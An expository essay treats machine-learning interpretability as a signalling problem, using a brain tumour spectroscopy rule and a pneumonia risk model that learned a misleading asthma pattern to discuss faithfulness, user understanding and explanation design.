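# Interpretability as a signalling problem: what a machine learning model conveys to its users

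## The gap between modelling data and extracting knowledge

Interpretability is how well a given person can take a correct and usable meaning from a machine learning model or its output. A model is a procedure, fitted to data, that turns inputs into a prediction, a score, a grouping or a piece of text. Each measured input is a feature, such as age or blood pressure in a model that estimates the risk of a heart attack. Fitting means adjusting the numbers inside the procedure until its outputs match known cases as closely as possible. Accuracy is how often, or how closely, the outputs match the truth on cases that developers kept out of the fitting.

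A model can be accurate and still leave its user knowing little. *Making machine learning models interpretable* (Vellido, Martín-Guerrero and Lisboa, 2012) pointed to a gap between modelling data and extracting knowledge from them. Knowledge extraction is the step from a fitted model to something a person knows and can use without the model. *Meaningful Models* (Condry, 2016) started from this observation and treated the gap as a problem of signalling, in which the model must present its output so that a user takes a specific meaning from it.

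### What an accuracy figure leaves out

A medical test illustrates the gap between modelling data and extracting knowledge. Suppose that 10,000 people are tested for a disease that 2% of them have, and that the test is correct for 90% of ill people and 90% of healthy people. Of the 200 ill people, 180 test positive. Of the 9,800 healthy people, 980 also test positive. Only 180 of the 1,160 people who test positive, or about 16%, are therefore ill. A patient who tests positive and hears that the test is 90% accurate may well conclude that their chance of being ill is also 90%.

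In general, let p be the share of people who are ill, s the share of ill people for whom the test is right, and c the share of healthy people for whom it is right. The chance that a person with a positive result is ill is then

s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)·(1 − p)).

Unlike s and c, p describes the people who take the test rather than the test itself. If 20% of the group were ill, a positive result from the same test would mean illness in 69% of cases, though accuracy would still be 90%. In the original group, a negative result is much more conclusive than a positive one, because only 20 of the 8,840 people who test negative are ill. A useless model can even be more accurate than the test. In the original group, a rule that outputs "healthy" for everybody is right 98% of the time but detects none of the people who are ill.

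The patient wants to know whether to worry or have a second test, and someone has to work out which number to use to answer that. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) makes the same complaint about the whole field, that the problems researchers set for their models often don't quite match the tasks people face.

### From the data to the domain expert

In their tutorial for a conference session on interpretable models, Vellido and colleagues describe a model as a formal representation of observed data that captures some of the regularities in them. They argue that these regularities become knowledge only when a person interprets them, and that human interpretation follows its own rules, which may differ from the algorithm's. People generalise from particular results using verbal metaphors, such as "if … then" rules, and visual ones, such as pictures in which nearness stands for similarity.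 Readers bring preconceptions to these metaphors, which makes interpretation partly subjective, but according to psychological work the authors cite, researchers can at least partly measure and control the influence of those preconceptions.

Users' preconceptions can shape how they interpret a model's output. In *Explanation Strategies as an Empirical-Analytical Lens*, Benjamin, Kinkeldey and colleagues (2021) describe a display they built for a natural history institution. It grouped the institution's research projects by theme, and they hoped it would help staff spot chances to work together across departments. The staff, who knew the research but had no training in machine learning, did not misread the display in a technical sense. But they tended to read their existing notions of the institution into it, and they took it "as things really are" when the designers had meant it as a proposal.

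Vellido and colleagues drew the whole process as a loop. Analysts first use machine learning tools to fit a model to data. They then interpret the model with methods suited to its type. They can read the weights of a linear formula directly, but they need additional tools to interpret a neural network. Their interpretation is still in their own terms, so they must translate it into the language of the domain expert, a person trained in the model's subject. The domain expert may then object that a measurement is unreliable, or that the model relies on a variable that should not matter. The analysts change the data or the model accordingly and repeat the process.

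Experts need a model explained in their own language. Doctors think in terms of patients' conditions, while the medical records fed to a model may use more than 10,000 diagnostic codes, as *Human in the loop learning of interpretable and intuitive representations* notes. An explanation in terms of those codes could be correct and still leave the doctor to translate it. According to Condry, human experts cannot modify the model or the data accurately or efficiently without results they can interpret.

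The tutorial goes further and claims that any model, however sophisticated, is powerless unless human experts can interpret it. This holds where a person has to act on the output and answer for the decision, as in medicine, the tutorial's main example. It is too strong as a general claim, because a spam filter is useful even if nobody interprets it.

### Three variables out of almost two hundred

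Their example is distinguishing a glioblastoma, which starts in the brain, from a metastasis, which has spread there from a cancer elsewhere in the body. When there is a single mass, the two can look much the same on an ordinary scan, but they are treated differently. Surgeons remove as much of a glioblastoma as they can, while the treatment of a metastasis depends on where the original cancer is and how far it has spread.

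Vellido, Romero and colleagues, in *Robust discrimination of glioblastomas from metastatic brain tumors*, tried to tell the two apart by magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which records signals from the chemicals in a small block of tissue as a curve with peaks. They sampled the curve at 195 frequencies. They did so for two echo times, that is, two settings of the delay before the scanner records its signal, since some chemicals show up better at one than at the other. To the data of 109 patients, 78 with glioblastoma and 31 with metastasis, they fitted a simple linear model. The procedure started from the full set of features, discarded those with the smallest weights, and repeated this until only a handful remained. The shortest rule to come out of it was

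a = 3.473 − 0.548·L2.32 + 0.484·L2.29 − 0.493·S2.32,

where L and S stand for the long and the short echo time and the numbers give positions along the curve. If a is above zero, the output is "metastasis"; if it is below zero, "glioblastoma".

The researchers had kept aside 40 further patients from three centres in the Barcelona area. On these the three-frequency rule was right 34 times, and so was a rule with five frequencies. The two rules made different mistakes:

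| Rule | Right, of 40 | Metastases found, of 10 | Glioblastomas recognised, of 30 | "Metastasis" outputs that were right | "Glioblastoma" outputs that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three frequencies | 34 | 7 | 27 | 7 of 10 | 27 of 30 |
| Five frequencies | 34 | 9 | 25 | 9 of 14 | 25 of 26 |

Both rules have an accuracy of 85%, compared with 75% for answering "glioblastoma" every time. With the five-frequency rule, a radiologist can rely more on the output "glioblastoma" but should be warier of "metastasis". The 2012 tutorial presents the three-variable result as combining high accuracy with maximum interpretability. For the diagnostic software that hospitals would use, however, the researchers chose the five-frequency rule because it struck a better balance between the two tumours. This made the results less legible. With three features, every patient is a point in a three-dimensional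 plot, and a plane separates the tumour types. Five features do not fit in such a plot, so the software was to show each patient as a dot on a line from −1 to 1.

The figures warrant some caution. The test included ten metastases, so one patient changes the detection rate by ten percentage points. The researchers reported the frequency selections that did best on the test patients, which inflates the result. Accuracy on the patients used for fitting was between 79% and 83%. The study scored the formula's predictions but did not test what radiologists concluded from them.

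A short rule did make errors easier to explain. Vellido, Romero and colleagues examined the six patients whom the five-frequency rule had misclassified and, for most of them, could name the frequencies with unusual readings. One curve was of poor quality, possibly because fat in the scalp had contaminated the signal. They concluded that whoever takes the scan must place the measured block of tissue by the same criteria as in the original data, which in terms of the loop is feedback to the data.

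Vellido and colleagues write that doctors need a clear basis for each decision, and one that complies with their guidelines, which often consist of simple and rigid scores. Doctors will therefore accept only a result that uses few variables, preferably the original measurements. This often rules out dimensionality reduction methods that blend many features into a few artificial ones, unless the analyst can translate the result back into the original measurements.

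There was little evidence, though, that smaller models are easier to understand. In *Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations* (2016), Bibal and Frénay quote a complaint from 2000 that no study had shown people to find smaller models more comprehensible, and they report that researchers were repeating it in 2011. They also cite a warning that medical experts may reject a decision tree with three nodes because it looks too simple. Doctors may therefore understand a model easily and still not accept it, so its size is at best a rough guide to what they will learn from it.

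### The same view a decade later

In *The importance of interpretability and visualization in machine learning*, Vellido (2020) argued that medical experts must help design how analysts interpret results, and that machine learning is otherwise unlikely to become part of routine care. This would involve domain experts earlier in the process instead of at the end.

European law had become a large part of the argument by the time of *The coming of age of interpretable and explainable machine learning models* (Lisboa, Saralajew and colleagues, 2023), which Vellido co-wrote. The paper distinguishes interpretable models from explainable ones. Experts in the field can follow the workings of an interpretable model easily and in a reasonable time, thanks to its design and their own knowledge, whereas they can follow an explainable model only afterwards, with additional tools. The paper also softens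 the earlier claim that every model needs a reader, accepting that interpretability matters in some domains and not in others.

The larger change concerns the audience. Where the tutorial had one domain expert in view, Lisboa and colleagues distinguish four parties with a claim to an explanation:

- the data subject, about whom the model helps to decide, such as an applicant for a loan;
- the auditor, who checks afterwards whether the process followed good practice;
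- the domain expert, who makes the decision and must know when and how to use the model;
- the machine learning expert, who wants to see how the model uses the data, for instance to catch a spurious correlation.

In the same hospital, doctors need explanations that fit their guidelines and working day, while patients need explanations that don't assume training. So nobody can certify a model as interpretable once and for all. *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) describes transparency as a relationship between an algorithm and its users rather than a property of the model.

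### Expert in what?

Writers on interpretability use the word "expert" inconsistently. Vellido and colleagues treat the domain expert as the receiver of the message, whereas Condry's abstract describes interpretable models as a bridge between "domain-expert authors and non-expert users". Yet the users in Condry's examples are doctors who work with diagnostic models and business managers who get a model's recommendations. These people are experts by any ordinary standard, and "non-expert" describes them only in the sense that they lack knowledge of machine learning.

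It is safer to treat knowledge of machine learning and knowledge of the domain separately. A machine learning expert can build and test models but may know little about their subject, while a domain expert knows the subject but may know nothing about models. A lay user has neither kind of training, and a few people have both. These differences affect what a display can leave unexplained. A radiologist will recognise the creatine peak in a spectrum without help but may never have heard of a model weight. The analyst who fitted the tumour rule could easily understand the weight but not recognise the peak.

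In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to placing users on a single scale from novice to expert. They classify a person's knowledge by its subject and its form. The subject may be machine learning, the domain of the data, or the setting in which people use the system, including its social setting. The form may be formal knowledge from textbooks, instrumental knowledge from practice with tools, or personal knowledge from experience. A patient may have no formal knowledge of a disease but a great deal of personal knowledge of living with it, which the label "lay user" hides. The scheme also separates what people know from what they want to achieve, since an auditor may need the same detail as a developer without having the developer's training.

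Researchers have not studied these groups evenly. Benjamin and colleagues found that interpretability research mostly looked at people with a formal education in machine learning, and that studies of lay users relied on paid online workers, far from any real setting. Subject experts seldom took part in studies in their own workplaces.

### Knowledge of the model, the data and the world

People can learn three different things from a model: how it computes its output, what patterns the data contain, and how the world works. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* notes that some authors use "interpretable" to mean that people can understand a model's mechanism, while others connect the term with discovering causes. *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (Roscher, Bohn and colleagues, 2019) similarly distinguishes algorithmic explanations, which aim to give the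 reasons for a model's decision, from scientific explanations. It argues that an algorithm alone usually cannot supply an explanation in the full sense. A scientist has to combine the model's output with domain knowledge to draw conclusions about nature.

In the tumour study's five-frequency rule, the reading that mostly reflects creatine, a chemical found in brain tissue, has a weight of −0.088, so a higher reading moves the output towards "glioblastoma". This is knowledge about the model, and anyone who can read the formula has it. In the patients' spectra, the average creatine reading was indeed higher for glioblastomas, which is knowledge about the data.

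The formula cannot settle whether glioblastomas really contain more creatine, so Vellido, Romero and colleagues turned to other research. Biopsies had shown about 3.15 micromoles per gram in glioblastomas and 1.85 in metastases, but a study of living patients had found no significant difference. They also warn that, because they had rescaled every spectrum to a common overall size, a metastasis rich in fat would show a smaller creatine reading even if its creatine content were the same. A doctor who inferred the tumour's chemistry from the weight would need the biopsies to support that inference.

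An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, whether or not anyone understands it. Lisboa and colleagues express this mathematically by saying that one should be able to rebuild the model's prediction f(x) for an input x from the parts of the explanation, φ₁ to φ_d, so that f(x) = g(φ₁, …, φ_d) as nearly as possible. A printout of every weight in a large neural network is completely faithful, but a doctor could not use it. If a model is mistaken about patients, a faithful explanation describes the mistake correctly, and a reader who takes it for a fact about patients will be wrong.

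An analyst can check faithfulness without involving users, but testing understanding requires them. In a simulation test, people see a set of inputs and predict what the model will output. For example, the three-frequency rule gives a sum of −1.34 for invented readings of 6, 5 and 8, so the correct prediction is "glioblastoma". A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong about the patient. Bibal and Frénay describe an early, related experiment in which people used the same sort of model presented as a tree, a table and written rules, while researchers recorded how accurate, quick and confident their answers were.

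A transfer test checks whether people have extracted knowledge from a model. They study what the model has learned, then do the task themselves on new cases, without the model. The examiner marks their answers against the truth and compares the scores with those from before the study period, or with those of people who studied in some other way. A radiologist with a pocket calculator would pass the simulation test on the tumour rule without a mistake, but might be no better at reading a spectrum the next day. A colleague who forgot every weight but learned to check the creatine peak might diagnose better and still be unable to predict the model's output.

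## The argument that interpretability means conveying a specific meaning

In formal logic, an interpretation maps the symbols of a formal system to the things and relations they stand for, whether or not anyone understands the mapping. Condry starts from this definition but treats interpretability less formally, as signalling to a user. Interpretability in this sense depends on how people attach meaning to symbols, and much of Condry's short workshop paper is about the psychology of concepts.

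### How a symbol gets its meaning

According to Condry, people constantly pick up regularities from their surroundings without noticing. These regularities have no name at first and consist of features, or measurable properties of what people perceive. A concept arises when the mind pairs a set of features with a symbol, usually a word. For example, the concept of a dog pairs the word "dog" with being furry and having two ears, four legs and a tail.

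Condry uses "feature" both for properties in a person's mind and for inputs to a model, which makes the two look more alike than they are. A doctor's concept of a disease may include how patients look and sound, which is not recorded in the data.

The next premise is that a symbol has no meaning apart from the features its reader attaches to it. Condry defines meaning as "the set of features associated with a symbol, given context". The word "tree" means nothing to someone who knows no English, while an English speaker can tell that "forest" is related because the two sets of features overlap. Condry supports the premise with latent semantic analysis, a technique that builds a map of words from the texts in which they occur. This support is modest, since the success of such maps is evidence about patterns of word use and much less about what goes on in a reader's head.

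A designer must therefore first decide what the reader should learn, then shape the output for that audience. For the medical test that is right 90% of the time, a designer who followed Condry would look for a way to present the fact that about one in six people with a positive result is ill, rather than a way to explain the 90%.

*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) writes the process as a chain:

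M → X → Y → M̂

The sender turns an intended meaning M into a signal X. The receiver gets Y, which may differ from X, and reconstructs a meaning M̂ from it. The two share no fixed codebook, so the receiver has to infer what the sender meant from context and expectation. A bad printout can make Y differ from X, but a reader who gets every number intact can still arrive at the wrong M̂. A display succeeds by Condry's standard if M̂ matches M.

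### The stone and the paperweight

Condry then separates form from function. The form of a thing is its particular set of properties, and its function is what it does in its surroundings. The function of a small grey stone on a sheet of paper is to press down, so in that setting the stone means "paperweight". A mug has a different form but could serve the same function. Similarly, "going to the store" and "heading to the store" are two forms with one function, while "heading" has another function in "heading the soccer ball".

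A risk score of 0.7 that a model displays on a screen is a form. In a clinic, its function may be to help doctors decide whom to scan, and in a research database it may be to select records for study, so the same number can have two meanings. If a developer replaced the number with a red light and doctors still ordered the same scans, the meaning, in Condry's sense, would stay the same.

The red light is a problem for the theory, though, because it may prompt the right action without teaching the doctor anything about the disease. If meaning is function, the light has conveyed everything it could, yet the paper's aim was to close the gap between modelling data and extracting knowledge. The theory works better for outputs that guide an action than for outputs meant to teach.

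### Familiarity and the three proposals

Condry also relies on a rule of thumb from Rüping's *Learning Interpretable Models* (2006), that "people tend to find those things understandable, that they already know". Rüping was mainly making a point about learning algorithms. Someone who has used one algorithm for years knows its weaknesses and can, for instance, spot the odd data points that distort its results. Switching to a theoretically better algorithm may then make the results worse, because the user can no longer correct them. Condry extends the rule to the wording and layout of output, and adds that people are more likely to trust and use information in a familiar form. But trust is different from understanding, and a familiar form can also lead people to trust a mistaken output.

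The first of three proposals is that authors state a model's function, meaning what inputs it needs, what its output is for, and which parts of it work unchanged in a new setting. If a model only explores data, its authors should stress that somebody still has to confirm the findings. Condry also advises authors to use few attributes, which simplifies the model's form and reduces the risk of fitting chance patterns in the data.

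The evidence that people prefer short rules is weak. *On Cognitive Preferences* (2018) collected about 3,000 judgments from online workers and found no strong preference for simple rules, and in some domains a weak preference for longer ones. The study measured how readily people accept a rule as an explanation (its plausibility), so short rules may still be easier to read.

Condry's second proposal is to fit the model into an existing process, so that users can tell from the work around it what the output is for. The third is to design the front end, the part of the software that users see, to translate the model's direct output into a familiar format. To judge the translation, Condry suggests asking whether users would recommend the tool, whether it makes their work more efficient, what its worst usability problems are and whether new versions fix them.

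None of these questions tests whether users understood the intended meaning. A pleasant and efficient screen could do well on all of them even if most of its users misread it. The paper also doesn't report an experiment. The psychology it cites is about how people learn concepts in general, so the three proposals are reasonable hypotheses about displays that still need testing.

### Clear but false, and true but new

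Rüping gives "Rhinoceroses can fly" as an example of a statement that is easy to understand but false. A display can also be easy to understand but wrong about the model. A successful signal therefore requires the intended meaning to be faithful to what the model computes, a condition that Condry leaves out.

Clarity and faithfulness pull against each other when a designer simplifies a model for its audience. Rüping's way of handling this is to pair a simple global model with more accurate local models that take over in certain regions C₁ to C_k. The user sets a limit τ, below one half, and the regions must satisfy

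P(C₁ ∪ … ∪ C_k) < τ,

so that a new case falls into one of them with a probability below τ. With τ = 0.1, the simple model matches the full one on more than 90% of cases. The regions must themselves be easy to describe, which lets the reader know where the simple account may fail.

The rule that people understand what they already know also makes it hard to explain how a model could teach them anything. Rüping notes that patterns are more informative when they contradict existing knowledge, and suggests that a simple global model may find only what experts already knew, while the interesting cases are among the exceptions.

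Part of the answer is that a new message can consist of familiar parts. Readers can understand the sentence about flying rhinoceroses even if they never believed in such animals before. Similarly, a radiologist who knows the peaks in a brain spectrum can learn a new combination of them. This is compatible with Condry's account of learning, in which new information changes old concepts and helps to form new ones. It is less clear what to do when a model has found a pattern for which its users have no concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words for such cases.

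### When the sender gains from being believed

Economists use "signalling" in a narrower sense. Econlib's *Michael Spence* explains that Spence showed why productive workers might get a formal education to prove their productivity to employers who cannot observe it. The signal works if it costs more for workers who are less productive. Suppose employers pay 2 to workers they believe to be productive and 1 to everyone else, and y years of schooling cost a productive worker y/2 and any other worker y. If employers take a year and a half of schooling as evidence of productivity, a productive worker pays 0.75 to gain 1. The other workers would have to pay 1.5 for the same gain, so they don't get the schooling, and employers can believe the signal.

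Condry's argument has no equivalent of that cost, because the designer and the user both want the user to be well informed. Spence (2001), in *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets*, remarks that signals are fairly simple when the parties share incentives. Errors can still occur, however. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026), a study of messages between language models, treats differences in interpretation as a separate problem from conflicts of interest, and finds that receivers differed in how they interpreted messages.

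*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company that builds skin cancer detection software wants to help the doctors who use it, whereas a bank that has refused a loan has no interest in helping the applicant contest the refusal. Methods that explain a single decision after the fact usually allow many different explanations, so the bank can choose one that suits its interests, and the applicant has no way to notice.

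The chosen explanation may even be true. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a rejected job applicant who is told that knowing the programming language Python would have led to an interview. The explanation appears next to an advertisement for a Python course. Other changes might also have led to an interview, but no advertiser was paying to promote them.

In the theory of Bayesian persuasion, which *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) takes from the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow, a sender can profit without lying by choosing what the receiver can find out. Suppose a hospital puts the chance that a new diagnostic model is good at 30% and will buy it only if that chance is at least 50%. The seller designs a trial that passes every good model and three in seven bad ones. The model then passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7·(3/7) = 0.6, and a pass raises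 the chance that it is good to 0.3/0.6 = 50%. The hospital therefore buys 60% of the time, even though it knows how the trial works and reasons correctly. If the trial exposed every bad model, the hospital would buy only 30% of the time.

In such a setting, receiving exactly the meaning the sender intended is no longer a success for the reader, because the sender chose that meaning for its own benefit. Such settings may be common. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that designers of AI systems have an overriding incentive to maximise usage instead of the user's benefit, and that users who know little about AI are most at risk. Readers then need a way to check the message, or a signal in Spence's sense. A seller's promise to pay for the model's errors might be such a signal, because it would cost the seller of a bad model more.

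### A shared vocabulary

Condry does not specify when a model's symbols and a reader's symbols mean the same thing. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) try to do so in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. They define interpretability relative to a particular user, who they assume has a fixed vocabulary, a way of judging how far each word applies to an object, and limited time or computing power. Such a user might judge an object to be round to degree 0.9 and small to degree 0.3, and so "small and round" to degree 0.27.

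A model is interpretable to a user under three conditions. First, the model's concepts must match the user's, so that any change that increases a concept for the user also increases the model's score for it. Enlarging a picture of an apple must raise the model's score for "size", though the amount doesn't matter. Second, the concepts alone must determine the output. If the model outputs "apple" because the object is small and round, a new background must not change that output. Third, the model may combine concepts only in ways the user can work through, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions even if each one is clear.

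The five-frequency rule for brain tumours does well on two of these conditions because its output depends on only five readings and a simple sum. Agreement on concepts is more doubtful. Because of the rescaling, a lot of extra fat could lower the creatine reading even if the tissue also contained slightly more creatine, so a radiologist might follow every step of the sum and still misunderstand one of its terms.

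Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. The language models they built to meet their conditions performed as well as equivalent opaque ones. But the conditions describe what an idealised user could understand. Real users may not use the vocabulary attributed to them, and their concepts may change as they learn.

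A related paper, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, turns the simulation test into an equation. Let f be the model, g the user's mental model of it, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The user can predict the model if

g(τ(x)) = τ(f(x))

for every input x. Translating the input and then predicting must give the same result as running the model and then translating its output. Nobody can check this case by case for a large model: even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. The paper also concludes that the ability to predict outputs is necessary for interpretability but not enough, because a user may get the right answers without understanding how the model works inside.

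### What readers do with a message

*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) divides explanation into two acts. An analyst first makes sense of the data, the model and its output, which Zhong calls sense-reading, and then explains them to someone else, which is sense-giving. The recipient has a different background and may take the explanation to mean something the analyst did not intend. On this account, a person selects what to show the recipient, rather than the model presenting its own output. Zhong proposes recording the source, assumptions and limitations of each claim in an explanation, but stresses that such a record does not establish that the explanation is faithful or that anyone has understood it.

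According to fuzzy-trace theory in psychology, people store a number in several ways at once, from the exact figure (the verbatim representation) to rougher versions of what it means (gists). *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski, 2020) gives the example of an F1 score of 0.66. The F1 score combines the share of a model's positive outputs that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A reader may retain "0.66", but also "better than the other model" or simply "predictive".

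For metastases, the five-frequency tumour rule has an F1 score of 0.75 and the three-frequency rule has a score of 0.70. A radiologist who remembered only the gist "the five-frequency rule is better" would have understood the figures but missed what matters at work, which is how much safer it is to rely on the output "glioblastoma" than on "metastasis". So the designer should choose a gist that helps readers make their decision, and make that the intended meaning.

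Gleaves and colleagues tested part of the theory with data scientists and subject experts, who tried out prototype systems that build models automatically. Of 86 recruits, 43 completed a test and filled in a long questionnaire about it. In their answers, being able to make sense of the results was statistically distinct from being able to explain how the system had produced them, with a correlation of only 0.33. Among the 38 people who had also completed a personality questionnaire, those who did better on tests of numeracy and of resisting a tempting wrong answer reported making more sense of the output. How much sense people reported making of the output also depended on which system they used, so design can help.

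The sample was small and unbalanced, and participants rated their own ability to make sense of the results, so someone who confidently misread them would have counted as understanding them. Rüping had warned in 2006 that it isn't enough to ask people whether they understand a model, because some will only claim to and others will have misunderstood it.

A more radical objection comes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who denied that communication moves information from one place to another. *Mind the Gap! Bridging Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Human Understanding* (Keenan and Sokol, 2023) applies his work to explanations of AI. Luhmann divided communication into three parts: a selection of information, an utterance that gives the selection a form, and an understanding, in which an observer tells the information apart from its form. Observers produce that understanding by their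 own rules. A doctor reads a prediction by the hospital's protocols, and a lawyer would read the same prediction differently.

If Luhmann is right, designers cannot convey a specific meaning and can only make some readings more likely than others. Keenan and Sokol infer that designers should build explanations people can question, reject and ask to see in another form. Condry's own premises also seem to support Luhmann's view, since a symbol that has no meaning apart from its reader's features cannot carry a meaning to that reader. The word "convey" is therefore too strong, but designers can still pursue the practical aim. A radiologist who misidentifies a patient's tumour has misunderstood, whichever theory of communication is true, and researchers can find that out by asking the radiologist.

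### Interpretability as a property of the model

The main rival to the signalling view is that interpretability is a property of the model itself. Zhong attributes to a line of research the view that a model with a transparent mechanism explains its outputs by default. Defenders of this view can point out that everyone has roughly the same mental limits. Rüping cites the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two. Nobody can follow a rule with a thousand conditions, whatever their training, so some models are opaque to every reader.

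A property of the model is also easier to measure. Experts are expensive and few, and the expert who judges a model has often helped to build it. Anyone can count the nodes in a decision tree and get the same answer. We can also learn something about people from such counts. Rüping describes a study by Morik and Mühlenbrock, who wrote out children's explanations of where the sun goes at night as logical rules. The formal complexity of the rules was related to how often children gave each explanation.

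The most persuasive argument concerns trust. A sender writes a message for a particular audience, but people the designer never had in mind can inspect a transparent model, including those who suspect the designer. For this reason, Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to allow the operator of an opaque model any discretion should forbid its use and favour models that are interpretable by construction.

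This is a good reason to prefer transparent models wherever sender and reader have opposing interests, but it doesn't show that readers will understand them. Miller's limit is on the number of items, and what counts as one item depends on the reader. A doctor, for example, can group a long list of symptoms under one disease. The same model may therefore be within one reader's limit and beyond another's. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) argues that transparency supplies the material, and that understanding comes from reasoning about it with background knowledge. Readers also need different levels of detail. Most people only need to know that a switch turns on a light, while an electrician has to know about the circuit. Transparency lets readers check what someone has told them about a model, but finding out what they have concluded from it requires studying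 the readers themselves.

### Five questions

Five questions make it possible to compare cases in which people see what a model has learned:

1. What had the model learned? Without an answer, nobody can say whether an explanation was faithful or a reader's conclusion correct.
2. What did people see? It may have been the whole model, a summary, a picture or a single output, and somebody selected it.
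3. Who were they? Their knowledge of the subject and of machine learning affects what they can take from a display, and so does any conflict of interest with the sender.
4. What did they take from it? This is the received meaning, which may differ from the intended one.
5. How did anyone check? A rating of one's own understanding is weaker evidence than a simulation test, and only a transfer test shows that people can use what they learned without the model.

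## A pneumonia risk model that doctors could read and correct

### Who could recover at home

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh tried to work out which adults with pneumonia could safely recover at home, where treatment was cheaper and, for mild cases, more comfortable. They had records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died there. Each record contained 46 features, such as age, blood pressure and findings on a chest X-ray. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compares eight kinds of model, fitted to 9,847 of the patients and tested on the other 4,352. With every model, the death rate was below 1.5% among the 30% or so of patients with the lowest predicted risk.

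One of the eight was a program that wrote "if … then" rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) shows that accuracy was a poor measure of these rules. The most accurate set correctly classified about 90% of the test patients, but only by marking almost everyone as low-risk, including 422 patients who died. The doctors on the project wanted about 99% of the patients marked low-risk to survive. A set of rules that met this standard marked 1,521 patients as low-risk, of whom 15 died. Its accuracy was 45%, because it put most of the survivors in the high-risk group.

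*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the program also produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. Doctors would expect the opposite, but the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The rule appears in neither of the 1990s papers, so the story comes from a much later account, though Caruana had first-hand knowledge from working on the original comparison.

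The project's most accurate models were neural networks. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) describes a second group of patients. On that group, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

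The team nevertheless judged the networks too risky to try on patients. If the rules contained the asthma pattern, the networks surely did too. The team could have fixed that, for instance by dropping asthma from the data, but they could not find out what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received more intensive treatment. If so, a network might have recommended sending them home. The team chose logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of the features. Its weight for asthma was wrong in the same way, but people could see it and change it.

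### A sum of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the same 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model. Statisticians have used such models since the 1980s, and *FlagGAM* (2026) describes how versions built from decision trees or neural networks have revived interest in them. If p is a patient's chance of dying, the pneumonia model has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

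The left side is the logarithm of the odds of dying. On the right, β₀ is a baseline, the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve that turns the value of one feature, such as age, into a number of points. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, and a reader can view it as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case with no pairs, where every curve is a straight line.

The curves come from many small decision trees, each of which uses a single feature and corrects some of the error left by the earlier trees. The age curve, for example, is the sum of all the trees that use age. The researchers then checked which pairs of features could explain the remaining error and kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which gave the model 56 terms in all. They also shifted every curve so that it averaged zero over the patients. Points above zero therefore mean a higher risk than the baseline,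 and a doctor can delete a curve without biasing the model's predictions overall.

Here is how the model would score one patient, with invented numbers:

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 |
| Age 75 | +0.3 |
| 35 breaths a minute | +0.5 |
| Asthma | −0.4 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.1 |
| Total | −1.7 |

A total of s points corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), so this patient's chance of dying is about 15%. If the hospital admits only patients whose risk is above 20%, this patient would go home. If a doctor deletes the asthma term, the total rises to −1.3 and the risk to 21%, and the hospital admits the patient. A doctor could also replace −0.4 with +0.4, which would raise the risk to 29%. But the doctor would have to choose the size of that number by judgement, because the hospital records contain no patients who stayed at home and so can't be used to check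 it.

Caruana and colleagues compared the additive model with others on the pneumonia data, and on a newer task with about 300,000 patients, which was to predict who would be back in hospital within 30 days. The AUCs were:

| Model | Form | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | weighted sum | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single features only | curves | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
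| Additive model with pairs | curves and heat maps | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | many large trees | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | many trees in sequence | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The two models at the bottom of the table are too large for anyone to read, yet neither was clearly better than the additive model with pairs. The table doesn't include the neural network from the 1990s, which scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these pneumonia patients. That would put it roughly level with the additive model.

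The readmission model, though, is readable only in a weaker sense, because it has more than 4,000 terms. The researchers showed just the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. For one patient, with a 93% predicted risk, these included 19 hospital stays in the previous twelve months. A doctor can follow such a list without knowing what is in the rest of the model.

### True of the data but dangerous as advice

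The additive model reproduced the asthma pattern. Its curve accurately represented both the model and the patients in the data. But a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk of that person dying if sent home, whereas the model estimated the risk of dying with the care hospitals usually gave.

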